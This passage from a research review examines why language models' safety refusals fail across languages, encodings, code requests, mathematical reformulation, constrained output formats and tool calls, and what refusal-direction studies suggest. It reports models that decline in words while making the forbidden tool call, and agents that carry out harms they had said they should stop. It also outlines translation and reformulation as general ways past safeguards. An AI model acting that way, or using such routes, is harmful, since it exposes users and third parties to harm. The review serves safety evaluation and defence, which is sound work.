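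These differences don't fully explain why Migone's rates are so much higher. For a model that is nearly perfect in English, the conditional rate should be close to the ordinary harmful-response rate in the other language. Zhang and colleagues' GPT and Claude configurations averaged 2–7% across all ten languages, well below Migone's minimum of 21.9%. Less familiar languages, worse translations, different requests and a stricter grader could each explain part of the gap. Welo Data's prompts include controversial and safe ones as well as harmful ones, so some of its unsafe answers may be milder than those in a test of harmful requests alone.

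Smaller recent tests gave results closer to those of Zhang and colleagues. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* reports that Llama-3.1-8B gave no unsafe answers to 75 English requests and 35 unsafe answers to 375 translated ones (9.3%). *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) concludes that translation alone is no longer enough to get past current safeguards.

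The studies disagree about whether English is usually a model's safest language. Welo Data says it is, but Zhang and colleagues found that it depends on the model family. Zhang's team has better evidence on this point because they compared the rates directly and checked the surprising cases by hand.

### Tests by governments and developers

Singapore's AI Safety Institute led a joint test with government bodies from Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the partners tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. Native speakers checked the translations, and human annotators made the final decision on whether each answer was acceptable.

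Both models did slightly worse in other languages than in English, but stayed within about 10–15% of their English performance. They did worse in Mandarin Chinese and Japanese as well as in Swahili.

The test measures more than the effect of translation. Of the 699 prompts in the full set, 251 try to override the model's instructions or extract secrets. An answer also had to be relevant to count as acceptable, so gibberish lowered the score even when harmless. Gibberish and invented facts were more common in Farsi, Telugu and Swahili. Most of the results come from a single run, and both models are now old.

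The annotators' observations may be more valuable than the scores. In Cantonese, Malay, Mandarin, Telugu and Swahili, the models sometimes gave a warning followed by partly harmful instructions. In French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, they tended to avoid blunt refusals, which would be impolite. A grader calibrated to English refusals could misclassify both kinds of answer.

Developers' own figures are less informative if they combine languages. For instance, Anthropic's pooled rate of 94.67% harmless responses in seven languages could reflect 99% in six of them and 69% in the seventh, if each contributed equally.

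Medical questions are a useful check for false refusals. *HealMed* (2026) counted explicit refusals by four commercial models in nine languages, with 400 questions in each. GPT-4o refused 2.0% of the questions in Zulu and 1.5% in Swahili, against 0.44% overall, so about 14 of its 16 refusals were in those two languages. GPT-5.4 refused about two of the 3,600 questions, and Gemini-3-Flash refused none. These newer models seem to rarely refuse ordinary medical questions, but questions that closely resemble harmful requests would be a harder test.

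### How much scarce text explains

Data scarcity has some effect. Zhang and colleagues found a gap larger than the language's general difficulty in 44% of requests in Javanese and 34% in Swahili, compared with 17–27% in the other seven languages. Answers in low-resource languages also varied more between repeated runs. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) reports that models refuse fewer harmful requests in lower-resource languages, even though harmfulness can still be detected in the model's internal representations.

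The relationship between a language's resources and how often a model accepts harmful requests varies between models. *Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI* examined the 24 official languages of the European Union and found a clear relationship for Mistral Large 2, but none for Llama 3.1 405B. It found no evidence that models refused harmless requests more often in languages with fewer resources.

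The amount of text available in a language is also a crude measure of its resources. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) points out that these include software tools, institutions and the role of speakers, as well as data. Polish and Thai have far better language technology than Yoruba, though researchers sometimes group the three together. More importantly, languages with little text online usually have few safety examples too, so a simple comparison between languages can't show whether failures come from the shortage of text or the shortage of safety examples.

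A model can look safer in a language it barely knows. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, found that a model without further safety training refused at a high rate in Hausa because it could hardly write the language, and almost all its refusals were of low quality. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* describes a similar failure to engage with requests in Yoruba.

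If this is common, harmful answers may be most frequent in languages that a model handles moderately well, where it is capable enough to help but its refusals do not yet carry over reliably. Improving a model's ability in a language could then make it less safe in that language for a while, as Llama3-8B became less safe in an encoding once it could read it. A developer that improves a model's Hausa should therefore repeat the Hausa safety tests, even if the earlier results were good.

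## Code, formal mathematics and fixed output formats

Translating a question about locks into Swahili doesn't change the kind of answer it calls for, but recasting it as a request for a program, a proof or a completed form does, so a different harm verdict may be justified. Few experiments can distinguish a justified change of verdict from an inconsistent one, so the evidence here is less direct than for encodings and human languages.

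### Requests for code

People who ask for harmful information in prose usually have to name the subject, but a request for a program can leave it out because programmers describe what software should do rather than what it is for. The same code for sending one message to 10,000 addresses might serve a newsletter or a spammer. In *When Harmful Intent Dissolves into Technical Detail*, Xu, Feng and colleagues (2026) identify this as a particular difficulty in cybersecurity. To judge such a request, a model has to work out what the finished program would do and who would want it, often without any alarming words in the request.

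Developers may also deliberately set different rules for code and prose. *PurpCode* (2025), which trains coding models to reason about safety, forbids any code with a recognised type of security weakness, even for teaching. It allows explanations of security unless they include details that would help someone carry out an attack. Under these rules, a teacher who wants to show students an insecure login page can get a general explanation of the flaw but not the code.

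In most measured comparisons, models refuse harmful requests less often when the output is code. Young and Moody (2026) mention their own unpublished test of 13 models specialised for coding in *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents*, a review of 13 sets of test prompts. The models refused nearly all requests for harmful information but refused matched requests for harmful software less often, with gaps ranging from 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points across models. The smallest gap shows that a model can specialise in coding without refusing harmful software requests much less often.

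I would be cautious about the size of the gap. *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (Young and Moody, 2026) provides 1,554 requests for code from four collections and 388 requests for information, all from AdvBench, for such comparisons. Young and Moody sorted existing requests into these two groups instead of writing each request both ways, so the groups may also differ in subject and bluntness. Without pairs, nobody can count how often the verdict changes when the same request takes another form. A better test would ask for a program and a description that serve the same harmful aim at the same level of detail.

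The sorting seems reliable. *Code as a Weapon* (Young and Moody, 2026) expanded the collection to 6,675 prompts and labelled them with a new panel of five judge models, only one of which was on the old panel. The two panels agreed on 94.45% of the 3,133 prompts that both had labelled.

Mixing the two kinds of request can badly distort a refusal rate. Suppose a model refuses 95% of requests for harmful information and 40% of requests for harmful code. It would refuse about 81% of AdvBench, where about three quarters of the requests are for information, but only 40% of RMCBench, a 2024 set made up entirely of coding requests. Someone comparing the two scores might think they came from different models.

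Refusal rates on RMCBench were also low. Eleven models refused 28.71% of its requests on average, and only 11.52% when the task started from existing code, such as completing a program or translating it into another programming language. The lower rate is partly defensible, since someone who wants a program translated already has the program. Newer models have replaced those tested, so these rates are weak evidence about current systems.

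### Surface notation and deep reformulation

In *Exposing LLM Safety Gaps Through Mathematical Encoding*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) found that mathematical notation alone had little effect on how often models gave harmful answers, but thoroughly reformulating the request had a large effect. Newer models were more resistant. The paper is mainly about getting past safeguards, so its details don't belong in a general reference.

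The Königsberg bridge problem is a harmless example of the difference between changing a problem's notation and reformulating it. In the 18th century, people in Königsberg wondered whether a walk could cross each of the city's seven bridges exactly once. Writing $B$ for the set of bridges and asking for a walk that uses every member of $B$ once changes only the notation, and anyone can change it back. Leonhard Euler reformulated the problem. In modern terms, his version has dots joined by lines, and the problem is whether more than two of the dots have an odd number of lines. It doesn't mention bridges or walking, and only a reader who knows what the dots stand for can apply the answer to Königsberg.

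Researchers can reverse a change of notation to confirm that the request is the same, but they can't do that with a reformulation, so the finding on mathematics is hard to interpret. The harm judgment mostly held when we can be fairly sure that the meaning was preserved, but we are less sure that the model was still facing the same request in the cases where its judgment changed. Some of the harmful answers probably show that the model changed its judgment of the same request, while others may answer a milder or more explicit request than the original.

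Deep reformulation also defeats simple safeguards. A filter for mathematical symbols would mostly catch students and engineers, and a list of dangerous words fails when the reformulated request contains none of them. The model has to work out what the problem describes. Sometimes it can't, because nothing in the conversation connects the symbols to the world, and then it has no good reason to refuse.

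A change of style, such as putting a question into verse or another tense, is usually a milder case, because the language stays the same and the expected answer often does too. The nearest recent measurement is of single-word substitutions, in *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026). They removed about 8–20% of the refusals that five Qwen3.5 models had given to one set of harmful requests. But the share of responses that a safety classifier marked as harmful rose by at most 2.6 percentage points, so most of the lost refusals did not become harmful answers.

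### Formats that leave no room for a refusal

Software that uses a model's answers often needs them in an exact format. A schema defines what the format permits, and constrained decoding enforces it while the model writes. *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026) explains the procedure. At each step, a separate program checks every token the model could write next. If a token would break the schema, the program sets its probability to zero, and the software picks the next token from the rest. Let $p_j$ be the model's original probability for token $j$, and let $m_j$ be 1 if the schema permits the token and 0 if it doesn't. The new probability is

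$$p'_j = \frac{m_j\,p_j}{\sum_k m_k\,p_k}.$$

A hypothetical cooking app asks a model "Is my pancake batter ready?" and accepts only "Yes" or "No". The model can't see the batter, so without that restriction it would probably say it can't tell. The numbers below are invented.

| First word of the answer | Unconstrained | With the yes-or-no schema |
|---|---|---|
| "I" (as in "I can't tell") | 90% | 0% |
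| "Yes" | 6% | 60% |
| "No" | 4% | 40% |

Six times out of ten, the app would report that the batter is ready. Users could not tell that the model had put 90% of its probability on an answer the schema excludes.

A safety refusal can disappear in the same way if a field accepts only listed values. A recipe schema with a text field for each step can hold "I can't help with that", but the app would then print the refusal as step 1.

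Evidence on how output constraints affect whether a model declines comes from small models and harmless tasks. In *Repair, Not Improvement*, Lee (2026) tested three versions of Qwen3 with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The models had to pick one of ten software tools for a request, or answer "None" if no tool suited it. Lee ran them in English and Korean on 200 requests, each presented once with a suitable tool on the list and once without. The models answered either freely or under a constraint that permitted only the ten tool names and "None".

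Although "None" was always available, the constraint made the models worse at declining in four of the six combinations of model and language, by as much as 29.5 percentage points. It did not make them reliably better in any combination. The largest model, working in English, correctly declined 57.0% of the time when answering freely and 48.2% under the constraint. All the models became better at choosing the right tool when there was one, so a developer who measured only that would see a clear improvement.

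Lee also compared the damage with how much probability the constraint removed. The amount removed was unrelated to the damage up to about 48%, but strongly predicted it beyond that. If this carries over to refusals, the risk is greatest when the model would otherwise be most likely to give an answer that the schema excludes, as with the pancake batter.

The smallest model's results in Korean show why it helps to test the parts of a constraint separately. Stopping its answers after one line lowered its accuracy at declining by 20.0 points, while restricting the permitted words raised it by 19.5. Comparing answers only with and without the full constraint would have shown almost no effect. Across all the models, most of the answers that the word restriction corrected had been unreadable before, so in those cases it repaired the output without improving the model's judgment.

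Other research suggests that constrained decoding reduces performance less than people think. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, tested eleven open models and traced most of the apparent loss to differences in the prompts and output formats compared, rather than to the blocking of tokens. A good test of refusals would therefore use three conditions: a plain request, the same request with an instruction to answer in JSON, and the request and instruction with the schema enforced. Neither Lee nor Nguyen and colleagues measured refusals of harmful requests, so the size of any effect on safety remains unknown.

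### A separate channel for refusals

The obvious remedy is to let the model refuse outside the required format. OpenAI does this in its service for producing JSON that follows a developer's schema. Its current documentation, *Structured Outputs*, explains that a refusal may not fit the schema, so the service returns it in a separate field called "refusal". The developer's software checks that field before using the answer. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API*, if the field is absent and the response was not cut short, the answer will reliably match the schema.

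Putting refusals in a separate field keeps them out of the data. A recipe app can then show the user a message instead of displaying the refusal as the first step of a recipe, and researchers can count refusals without guessing from the wording. This works only if developers write the few lines of code that check the field.

The refusal field is meant for safety refusals and doesn't solve the problem with the batter. OpenAI warns that the model will always try to follow the schema and may invent values when the input is unrelated to the schema. OpenAI suggests telling the model to return empty values or a particular sentence then. For a yes-or-no question, the simplest solution is to allow a third answer, "Can't tell".

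Developers who run open models with their own constrained decoding have to build a refusal option into the schema. Lee's results suggest that this may not be enough, because a model can choose that option less often than it would refuse in free text. Developers should therefore run the same harmful requests with and without the schema, along with closely matched harmless requests to check that the new option doesn't cause unnecessary refusals.

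### Refusing in words but not in actions

A tool call is a fixed format with direct consequences. The model writes a function's name and input values, and other software carries out the call, for example by sending a payment or retrieving a medical record.

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, tested whether models that refuse a request in chat also refuse to act on it. They wrote requests about finance, healthcare, education and law, and presented each one in an ordinary chat and again with tools available. A third version added pressure to comply, which makes it a different request by this report's standards. Twenty fixed rules determined whether a tool call was unsafe, for instance because it requested protected data or lacked a required approval. The table gives results in percent for 384 harmful requests per model. The last three columns show how often a request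 refused in chat led to an unsafe call.

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call, all system prompts | Neutral system prompt | Safety reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75.3 | 51.9 | 63 | 39 |
| Mistral-7B | 43.5 | 28.7 | 25 | 23 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76.0 | 22.9 | 37 | 11 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63.3 | 13.2 | 25 | 3 |
| Command R 7B | 66.7 | 9.8 | 8 | 4 |

A safety reminder in the system prompt helped Gemma-3-27B a great deal but Mistral-7B hardly at all. False alarms explain little of the gap, since the rules flagged only 1.4–3.4% of harmless runs with tools.

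Command R 7B looks safest mainly because it rarely uses tools. It called a tool for only 11% of the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. It also called a tool for only 40% of harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama-3.1-70B. The effect is more extreme when a model can't read an encoding, because it then gets a perfect safety score by being unable to act on any request.

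These rates don't isolate the effect of the format, because the wording and the situation also differ. The chat prompts never mention tools, while the other prompts name the tools to use, which may encourage a model to act. A model in a plain chat may also decline partly because it has no way to do what the user wants. Gupta and colleagues' figures are best read as a warning that chat refusals are a poor guide to actions.

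A model can even refuse a request in words and still act on it. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six commercial and open models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and found that all of them sometimes declined a request in text while also making the forbidden tool call. Many of the prompts were deliberate attempts to get round safeguards, so the rates don't describe ordinary use. But *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) reports the same behaviour in open models given plain harmful requests. The models called a search tool, then declined in words.

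A separate refusal channel can't fix this, because the refusal comes after the software has carried out the call. It may still stop the model from passing on search results, but it can't reverse a payment. For actions like payments, a safeguard has to assess the call itself before the software carries it out.

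## Recognising harm and refusing as separate steps

When a model refuses a harmful request in English but answers it once it is translated into Swahili, it could have failed in any of three ways, and the answer alone doesn't show which. The model may not have understood the request (a comprehension failure). It may have understood the request without marking it as harmful (a recognition failure). Or it may have marked the request as harmful and still not refused (an action failure).

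The fix depends on whether the model failed to recognise the harm or recognised it but failed to refuse. A model that can't read Swahili well has to learn more Swahili, whereas one that already recognises the harm in a Swahili request may need only a small adjustment to refuse it.

| Failure | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|
| Comprehension | The model also fails on harmless requests in the same form, or can't restate the request in plain English |
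| Recognition | The model handles harmless twins well, but a probe can't tell them from the harmful requests |
| Action | A probe can tell them apart, and strengthening the harm signal makes the model refuse |

These boundaries blur in practice, because a model can understand a request partly or register its harm faintly.

Comprehension failures should lower the harmful-response rate, as they did with unreadable encodings. *SpeechJBB* (2026) tested this with spoken requests. When requests mixed two languages, the models answered fewer of the harmless ones (55.7%, down from 70.9%) and gave more off-topic replies (16.7%, up from 4.6%). These changes show that the models understood less, but their harmful-response rate rose from 16.4% to 20.9%, which misunderstanding alone can't explain. Such comparisons need a grader that separates off-topic answers from harmful ones and from refusals, as *TukaBench*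 (2026) does for African languages.

### How researchers compute a refusal direction

Telling recognition failures from action failures usually means looking at activations. Researchers record them at one layer and one position in the prompt, as they would for a probe, and average the harmful and the harmless prompts separately. The refusal direction is the difference between the averages:

$$r = \bar{h}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{h}_{\text{harmless}}.$$

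They repeat this for many layers and positions and keep the direction that has the most influence on refusals.

Suppose each activation has two numbers, though real ones have thousands. Two harmful English prompts produce the activations (4, 3) and (6, 5), which average (5, 4). Two harmless ones produce (1, 0) and (3, 0), which average (2, 0). Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one gives the refusal direction, (3, 4). Its length is 5, so dividing by 5 gives (0.6, 0.8), a direction of length 1. A prompt's score is 0.6 times its first number plus 0.8 times its second.

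| Prompt | Activations | Score |
|---|---|---|
| English, harmful | (4, 3) | 4.8 |
| English, harmful | (6, 5) | 7.6 |
| English, harmless | (1, 0) | 0.6 |
| English, harmless | (3, 0) | 1.8 |
| Language A, harmful | (3, 1) | 2.6 |
| Language A, harmless | (1, −1) | −0.2 |
| Language B, harmful | (2, 1) | 2.0 |
| Language B, harmless | (1, 2) | 2.2 |

If the model refuses whenever the score exceeds 4, it refuses both harmful English prompts and answers everything else. In language A, the harmful prompt scores too low to trigger a refusal, but a cutoff of 1 would still separate it from the harmless one, so this is an action failure. In language B, the harmless prompt scores higher than the harmful one, so no cutoff would refuse only the harmful prompt. The scores can't show whether the model missed the harm or misread the words.

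In English, a well-trained model refuses nearly all the harmful prompts and answers nearly all the harmless ones, so the difference between the averages in the formula could reflect harm, the decision to refuse, or both.

### Evidence that harm and refusal are separate

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, resolved this ambiguity by testing harmful requests that a model answers and harmless ones that it refuses. They recorded activations at the last token of the user's request and at the end of the whole prompt, after the markers that close the user's turn. At the last token of the request, harmful requests produced similar activations whether or not the model went on to refuse them. By the end of the prompt, activations were similar across the requests that the model would refuse, including the harmless ones.

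The two positions give different directions, one for harmfulness and one for refusal. The cosine similarity between the two, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, was only about 0.1 in Llama 2.

Zhao and colleagues tested the directions by asking models whether a request could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". For a request about making a cake, a model normally answers "No". Strengthening the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while strengthening the refusal direction left it at "No". For a request about making a bomb, the normal answer is "Certainly", but strengthening the refusal direction changed it to "No", a denial that a bomb could cause harm. This makes sense if the refusal direction promotes words of refusal rather than a judgment of harm.

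Commenting on a blog version of *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a reader objected that answering "No" is not the same as declining to answer. The researchers accepted that the "refusal direction" may work shallowly, by eliciting typical refusal words. This is more of a problem for the direction's name than for the claim that harmfulness and refusal are separate signals.

*SafeDepth* (2026) found a similar separation. Of 200 harmful prompts, 62 registered as dangerous midway through the network but still got a harmful answer. Both studies show that action failures happen, but neither examines changes of form, so they don't establish how often translation causes these failures. They have also prompted attempts to fix the problem, such as *HARC* (2026), which trains a model to link the two directions.

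### A direction shared between languages

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, measured whether refusal works in the same way across 14 languages. They used Google Translate to produce 572 harmful prompts in each language and counted how often models complied. Some of the results, in percent:

| Model | English | German | Korean | Yoruba |
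|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | 1.9 | 3.5 | 29.2 | 82.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.6 | 13.5 | 23.4 | 74.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.4 | 1.4 | 7.9 | 56.6 |

The researchers then computed a refusal direction from English prompts alone and found that changing its strength affected refusals in all the other languages, though less in Yoruba. Directions computed from German, Chinese and Thai prompts had much the same effect, and the directions for different languages were roughly parallel. Strengthening the English direction in Gemma-2-9B reduced compliance to zero in most languages, but only from 58% to 28% in Yoruba.

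Wang and colleagues suggest that, although the languages share a refusal direction, the model refuses much less in some of them because it has more trouble recognising harm. Outside English, the activations for harmful and harmless prompts overlap more, so many harmful prompts fall between the two groups. They measured the separation with a silhouette score, which is higher when two groups are compact and far apart. For Llama3.1-8B, it was 0.50 in English and 0.22 in German.

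Yoruba scored 0.32, better than German, although the model complied with 82.9% of the Yoruba prompts and 3.5% of the German ones. Wang and colleagues say that the harmful Yoruba prompts form a compact group that is still poorly separated from the harmless ones. They may be right, but then the score is a poor measure of how well harmful prompts are separated from harmless ones, and the evidence for a recognition failure is weaker than it first appears.

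*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-14B with three more languages. The model complied with 4.9% of harmful prompts in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. Strengthening the English direction nearly eliminated compliance in Belarusian but left it at 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik. Directions computed from Bashkir and Tajik prompts were unreliable, even when applied to the same language. This is unsurprising, since the model rarely refuses in either language, leaving few refusals from which to compute a direction.

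So the last step, producing a refusal, seems to be largely shared between languages, but requests in some languages barely trigger it. These experiments don't show whether this is because the model doesn't recognise the harm or because recognising it doesn't lead to a refusal.

### Is the harm still readable?

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* attributes these failures to the connection between recognising harm and refusing. Across 23 languages, three models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in high-resource languages but only 43.9% in low-resource ones. A direction computed only from high-resource languages still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones, with an AUC above 85% in most languages, but the scores of harmful prompts had shifted downwards, as in language A. Strengthening the direction restored many refusals, and low-resource languages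 needed a larger increase.

The models still failed to refuse some harmful prompts after the researchers set a separate cutoff for each language and strengthened the direction whenever a classifier flagged a prompt. The classifier had correctly flagged 68% of these prompts in Qwen2.5-7B, but only 6% in Gemma-2-9B. Qwen's remaining failures were therefore mostly prompts that had been recognised as harmful but not refused, while Gemma's were mostly prompts that the classifier had missed.

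The weakness is the choice of harmless prompts, which were ordinary instructions that looked nothing like the harmful ones. A classifier could therefore separate the two by alarming words or typical length. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, found that length alone separated sets like these with an AUC of 69%. They then trained probes on English prompts and tested them on translations. The harmless prompts were either ordinary instructions or worded much like harmful ones. The table gives the AUC for Qwen2.5-7B, in percent.

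| Language | Ordinary harmless prompts | Similar-looking harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| English | 100.0 | 99.7 |
| French | 100.0 | 99.3 |
| Hindi | 100.0 | 93.1 |
| Telugu | 99.8 | 79.1 |
| Swahili | 99.1 | 78.6 |
| Amharic | 97.7 | 56.1 |

In Amharic, the probe's performance fell from nearly perfect to little better than guessing. A second model, Aya-Expanse-8B, showed the same pattern. Much of the apparent recognition of harm in low-resource languages was probably recognition of a type of sentence.

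I would not conclude that these are all recognition failures. A model has to understand one particular word to tell killing a process from killing a person, and it may not know that word in Amharic. The prompts also came from a small translation program, and one wrong word can reverse the correct label. Balani and Panda reply that Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese had similar translation scores, yet the AUC fell by 21 points in Telugu, 4 in Arabic and 2 in Vietnamese. Poor translation is therefore unlikely to explain the whole pattern, but poor comprehension still could.

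The strongest evidence for an action failure comes from a larger model trained for Indian languages. In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) tested Sarvam-30B in English and five Indian languages, pairing each harmful request with a similar harmless one. In the middle layers, the harm directions for English and the Indian languages were nearly parallel, with a cosine similarity of 0.90. When they strengthened that direction while the model wrote its answer, it refused 65% of the harmful Indian-language requests it had previously answered, but only 4% of the harmless ones. When they strengthened a random direction by the same amount, the model refused about 13% of the time.

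They also found a possible reason for the failure. Sarvam-30B passes each token through a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. The experts most closely associated with harm overlapped considerably between English and the Indian languages in the middle layers, but hardly at all in the last layer. A harm judgment that the languages share may therefore reach the output by separate routes, some less reliable.

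Even here, the harm signal was weaker in the Indian languages, with a length between 22 and 25, compared with 37.4 in English. The failure is mainly in refusing, but weaker recognition probably contributes. Li and colleagues found that the signal also weakened when requests were encoded.

### Languages in which the signal nearly disappears

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, dispute that models have a single representation of harm that works in every language. They studied Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili in open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Native speakers corrected machine translations of harmful prompts and wrote versions adapted to local culture.

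Their main measure is how much of the English direction survives in another language. If $r_{\text{en}}$ is the English direction and $r_\ell$ is the difference between average harmful and harmless activations in language $\ell$, the retained share is

$$\frac{r_{\text{en}} \cdot r_\ell}{r_{\text{en}} \cdot r_{\text{en}}} \times 100\%.$$

In the two-number example, the difference in language A is (2, 2), so the retained share is (3 × 2 + 4 × 2) / 25, or 56%. In language B the difference is (1, −1), and the share is −4%.

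Oppong and colleagues give figures for 12 combinations of model and language. For literal translations, the retained share was below 10% in 11 of them and negative in six. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27%. The models also rarely began a standard refusal, with an average probability of about 1% for both the literal and the culturally adapted prompts.

This conflicts with Wang and colleagues' result less than the titles suggest, because their claim of universality covers only languages in which a model already refuses reliably. It is harder to reconcile with the claim that harm stays readable in low-resource languages. A small positive share is compatible with good separation if the scores vary little, but a negative share isn't, because it means that harmful prompts score lower on average than harmless ones. The studies used different prompts and layers, which may explain some of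 the conflict.

Oppong and colleagues interpret their results as action failures, in which models understand the request but don't connect it to a refusal. In one example that fits this interpretation, Mistral complied with a harmful request in fluent Swahili. But native speakers found that most of the models understood Twi and Amharic poorly, repeated themselves and switched languages. The two kinds of prompt produced nearly identical differences, with cosine similarities of at least 0.95, but both calculations subtract the same harmless average, so the results could look alike even if the model understood neither version well. The study is good evidence that the English signal doesn't carry over, but comprehension failures could explain much of that. Oppong and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational.

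In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) used 18 languages in four groups, from high-resource to low-resource. They paired each of 385 harmful prompts with a harmless one of the same structure, and altered both in four ways: full translation, mixing languages, writing a translation in another script, and translating repeatedly back and forth. The last method is meant to let the meaning drift, so some of the altered prompts may no longer make the same request.

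Probes trained separately in each language detected harm in translated prompts with an AUC of at least 85% in the three better-resourced language groups, but fell almost to chance in the late layers for Yoruba and Zulu. Ifebi and colleagues classified most failures as mixed, meaning that the harm and refusal signals were both weak. They found no case in which a strong harm signal failed to produce a refusal. Their results therefore suggest that in languages such as Hindi, the model recognises harm but too weakly to trigger a refusal, while in languages such as Yoruba, it fails to recognise the harm or to understand the prompt.

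Two details of the method make that conclusion less secure. The harmless twins replace alarming words with pleasant ones, so a probe could again succeed just by detecting those words. The method also counted any answer that wasn't a refusal as compliance if it was long enough and in a plausible language, so a fluent answer to a misunderstood question would look like a safety failure.

Together, the studies suggest that the main failure depends on the model's proficiency in the language. When proficiency is high, as with Sarvam-30B in Hindi, the harm signal is usually present but the model doesn't refuse. When proficiency is low, the signal itself is faint or missing, and nobody has yet cleanly separated failing to understand the request from failing to recognise its harm.

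### Do larger models fail in the same way?

Most of these models have between 7 and 14 billion parameters, and the largest has about 30 billion. Comprehension failures should become rarer in larger models, and some direct evidence supports this. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* examined answers that a grader had labelled as not harmful. For models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, only 40% of the Chinese and Hindi answers in the sample were real refusals. About half either declined because of the language or were unusable. For commercial models and models with 27 to 31 billion parameters, real refusals made up 70–91% of these answers in every language tested.

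Action failures may not disappear so easily. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer through its screens. When asked about the pages they had seen, the agents usually said they should stop before a harmful step. Yet 81–89% of the harms they carried out were ones they had said they should stop. Prompting them to check just before the step reduced harmful actions by only 5 to 12 percentage points. The tasks didn't involve translating a request into another form, but the results suggest that a more capable model won't necessarily act on the harm it recognises.

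A model can reason in English and still fail to refuse harmful requests written in another language. Sarvam-30B wrote its reasoning mostly in English even when the request was in an Indian language, but it answered some harmful requests that it would have refused in English.

The internal details of refusal probably differ between models. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, compared four open models and found that refusal depended on a narrow harm signal in OLMo-3-7B but drew on broader moral content in Llama-3.1-8B. In GPT-OSS-20B, reasoning could either lead to a refusal or prevent one. If models this close in size differ so much, a direction measured in one of them is weak evidence about a commercial model many times larger.

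Outside researchers can't inspect the activations of those commercial models, but they can use separate conversations to test whether a model can restate a request in plain English, whether it says the same request is harmful, and whether it refuses it. A model that restates the request and calls it harmful but doesn't refuse probably has an action failure, although asking about harm may itself prompt a judgment that the model wouldn't otherwise have made.

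## Training models to answer every form alike

A training method is most useful if its effect carries over to forms that the training data left out, because people can write a request in more forms than developers can train on. If a model refuses a harmful request in English but not in Bengali, developers can train it to refuse in Bengali, but they can't do this for every form.

Developers can train a model on safety examples in more forms. They can also use consistency training, which teaches the model to respond to an altered prompt as it does to the original, or teach it to reason about a written policy before answering. A model that has learned why to refuse should handle new forms better than one that has only seen examples, but few experiments have tested this directly.

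### Adding examples in other languages

Extra training examples can work well in the form they cover. Li and colleagues made Llama3-8B much safer in an encoding by adding refusals written in that encoding to its training data, whereas adding refusals in plain English barely helped.

Safety training has been harder in low-resource languages. *A Survey on Large Language Models with Multilingualism* (2024) describes an early experiment in which safety training improved a model's behaviour when done in high-resource languages but had a negligible effect in low-resource ones. One possible cause is poor data. Developers often use preference training, which shows a model a better and a worse answer to the same request and makes the better one more probable. If a translation program has garbled both answers, the model learns from garbled text.

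Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, tried to solve this by using the model's behaviour in English as a guide. Their method, Multilingual Reward Gap Optimization, starts by measuring how strongly a model prefers a safe answer $y_s$ to a harmful answer $y_h$ when it receives request $x$:

$$RG = \frac{1}{|y_s|}\log \pi(y_s \mid x) - \frac{1}{|y_h|}\log \pi(y_h \mid x).$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to answer $y$, and $|y|$ is the answer's length in tokens. Dividing by length matters because harmful answers tend to be longer than refusals, and every extra token makes a text less probable.

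For Llama-3.1-8B, the average gap was 1.58 in English and 0.05 in Swahili. A typical token of the safe answer was therefore about 4.9 times as probable as a typical token of the harmful one in English, but only 1.05 times as probable in Swahili.

Training then minimises the average of

$$\left(\beta\, RG_{\text{target}} - RG_{\text{English}}\right)^2 + \left\|h - h_0\right\|^2.$$

The first term moves the gap in the target language towards the gap for the same request in English. A frozen copy of the model supplies the English value, and $\beta$ is a scaling factor, set to 1 for Llama. The second term protects the model's English by keeping $h$, the model's activations at the end of each English prompt, close to $h_0$, their values before training.

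Zhao and colleagues built a small training set from 100 harmful requests, using the model's own English refusals as the safe answers, and translated everything into six languages with Google Translate. The table shows the percentage of MultiJail requests that the models failed to refuse properly before training, after a standard form of preference training (DPO), and after the new method (MPO).

| Language | Llama, before | Llama, DPO | Llama, MPO | Qwen2.5-7B, before | Qwen2.5-7B, MPO |
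|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 14.6 | 6.3 | 2.2 | 12.7 | 7.3 |
| Chinese | 20.3 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 10.2 | 6.7 |
| Korean | 52.4 | 15.9 | 4.8 | 15.9 | 8.9 |
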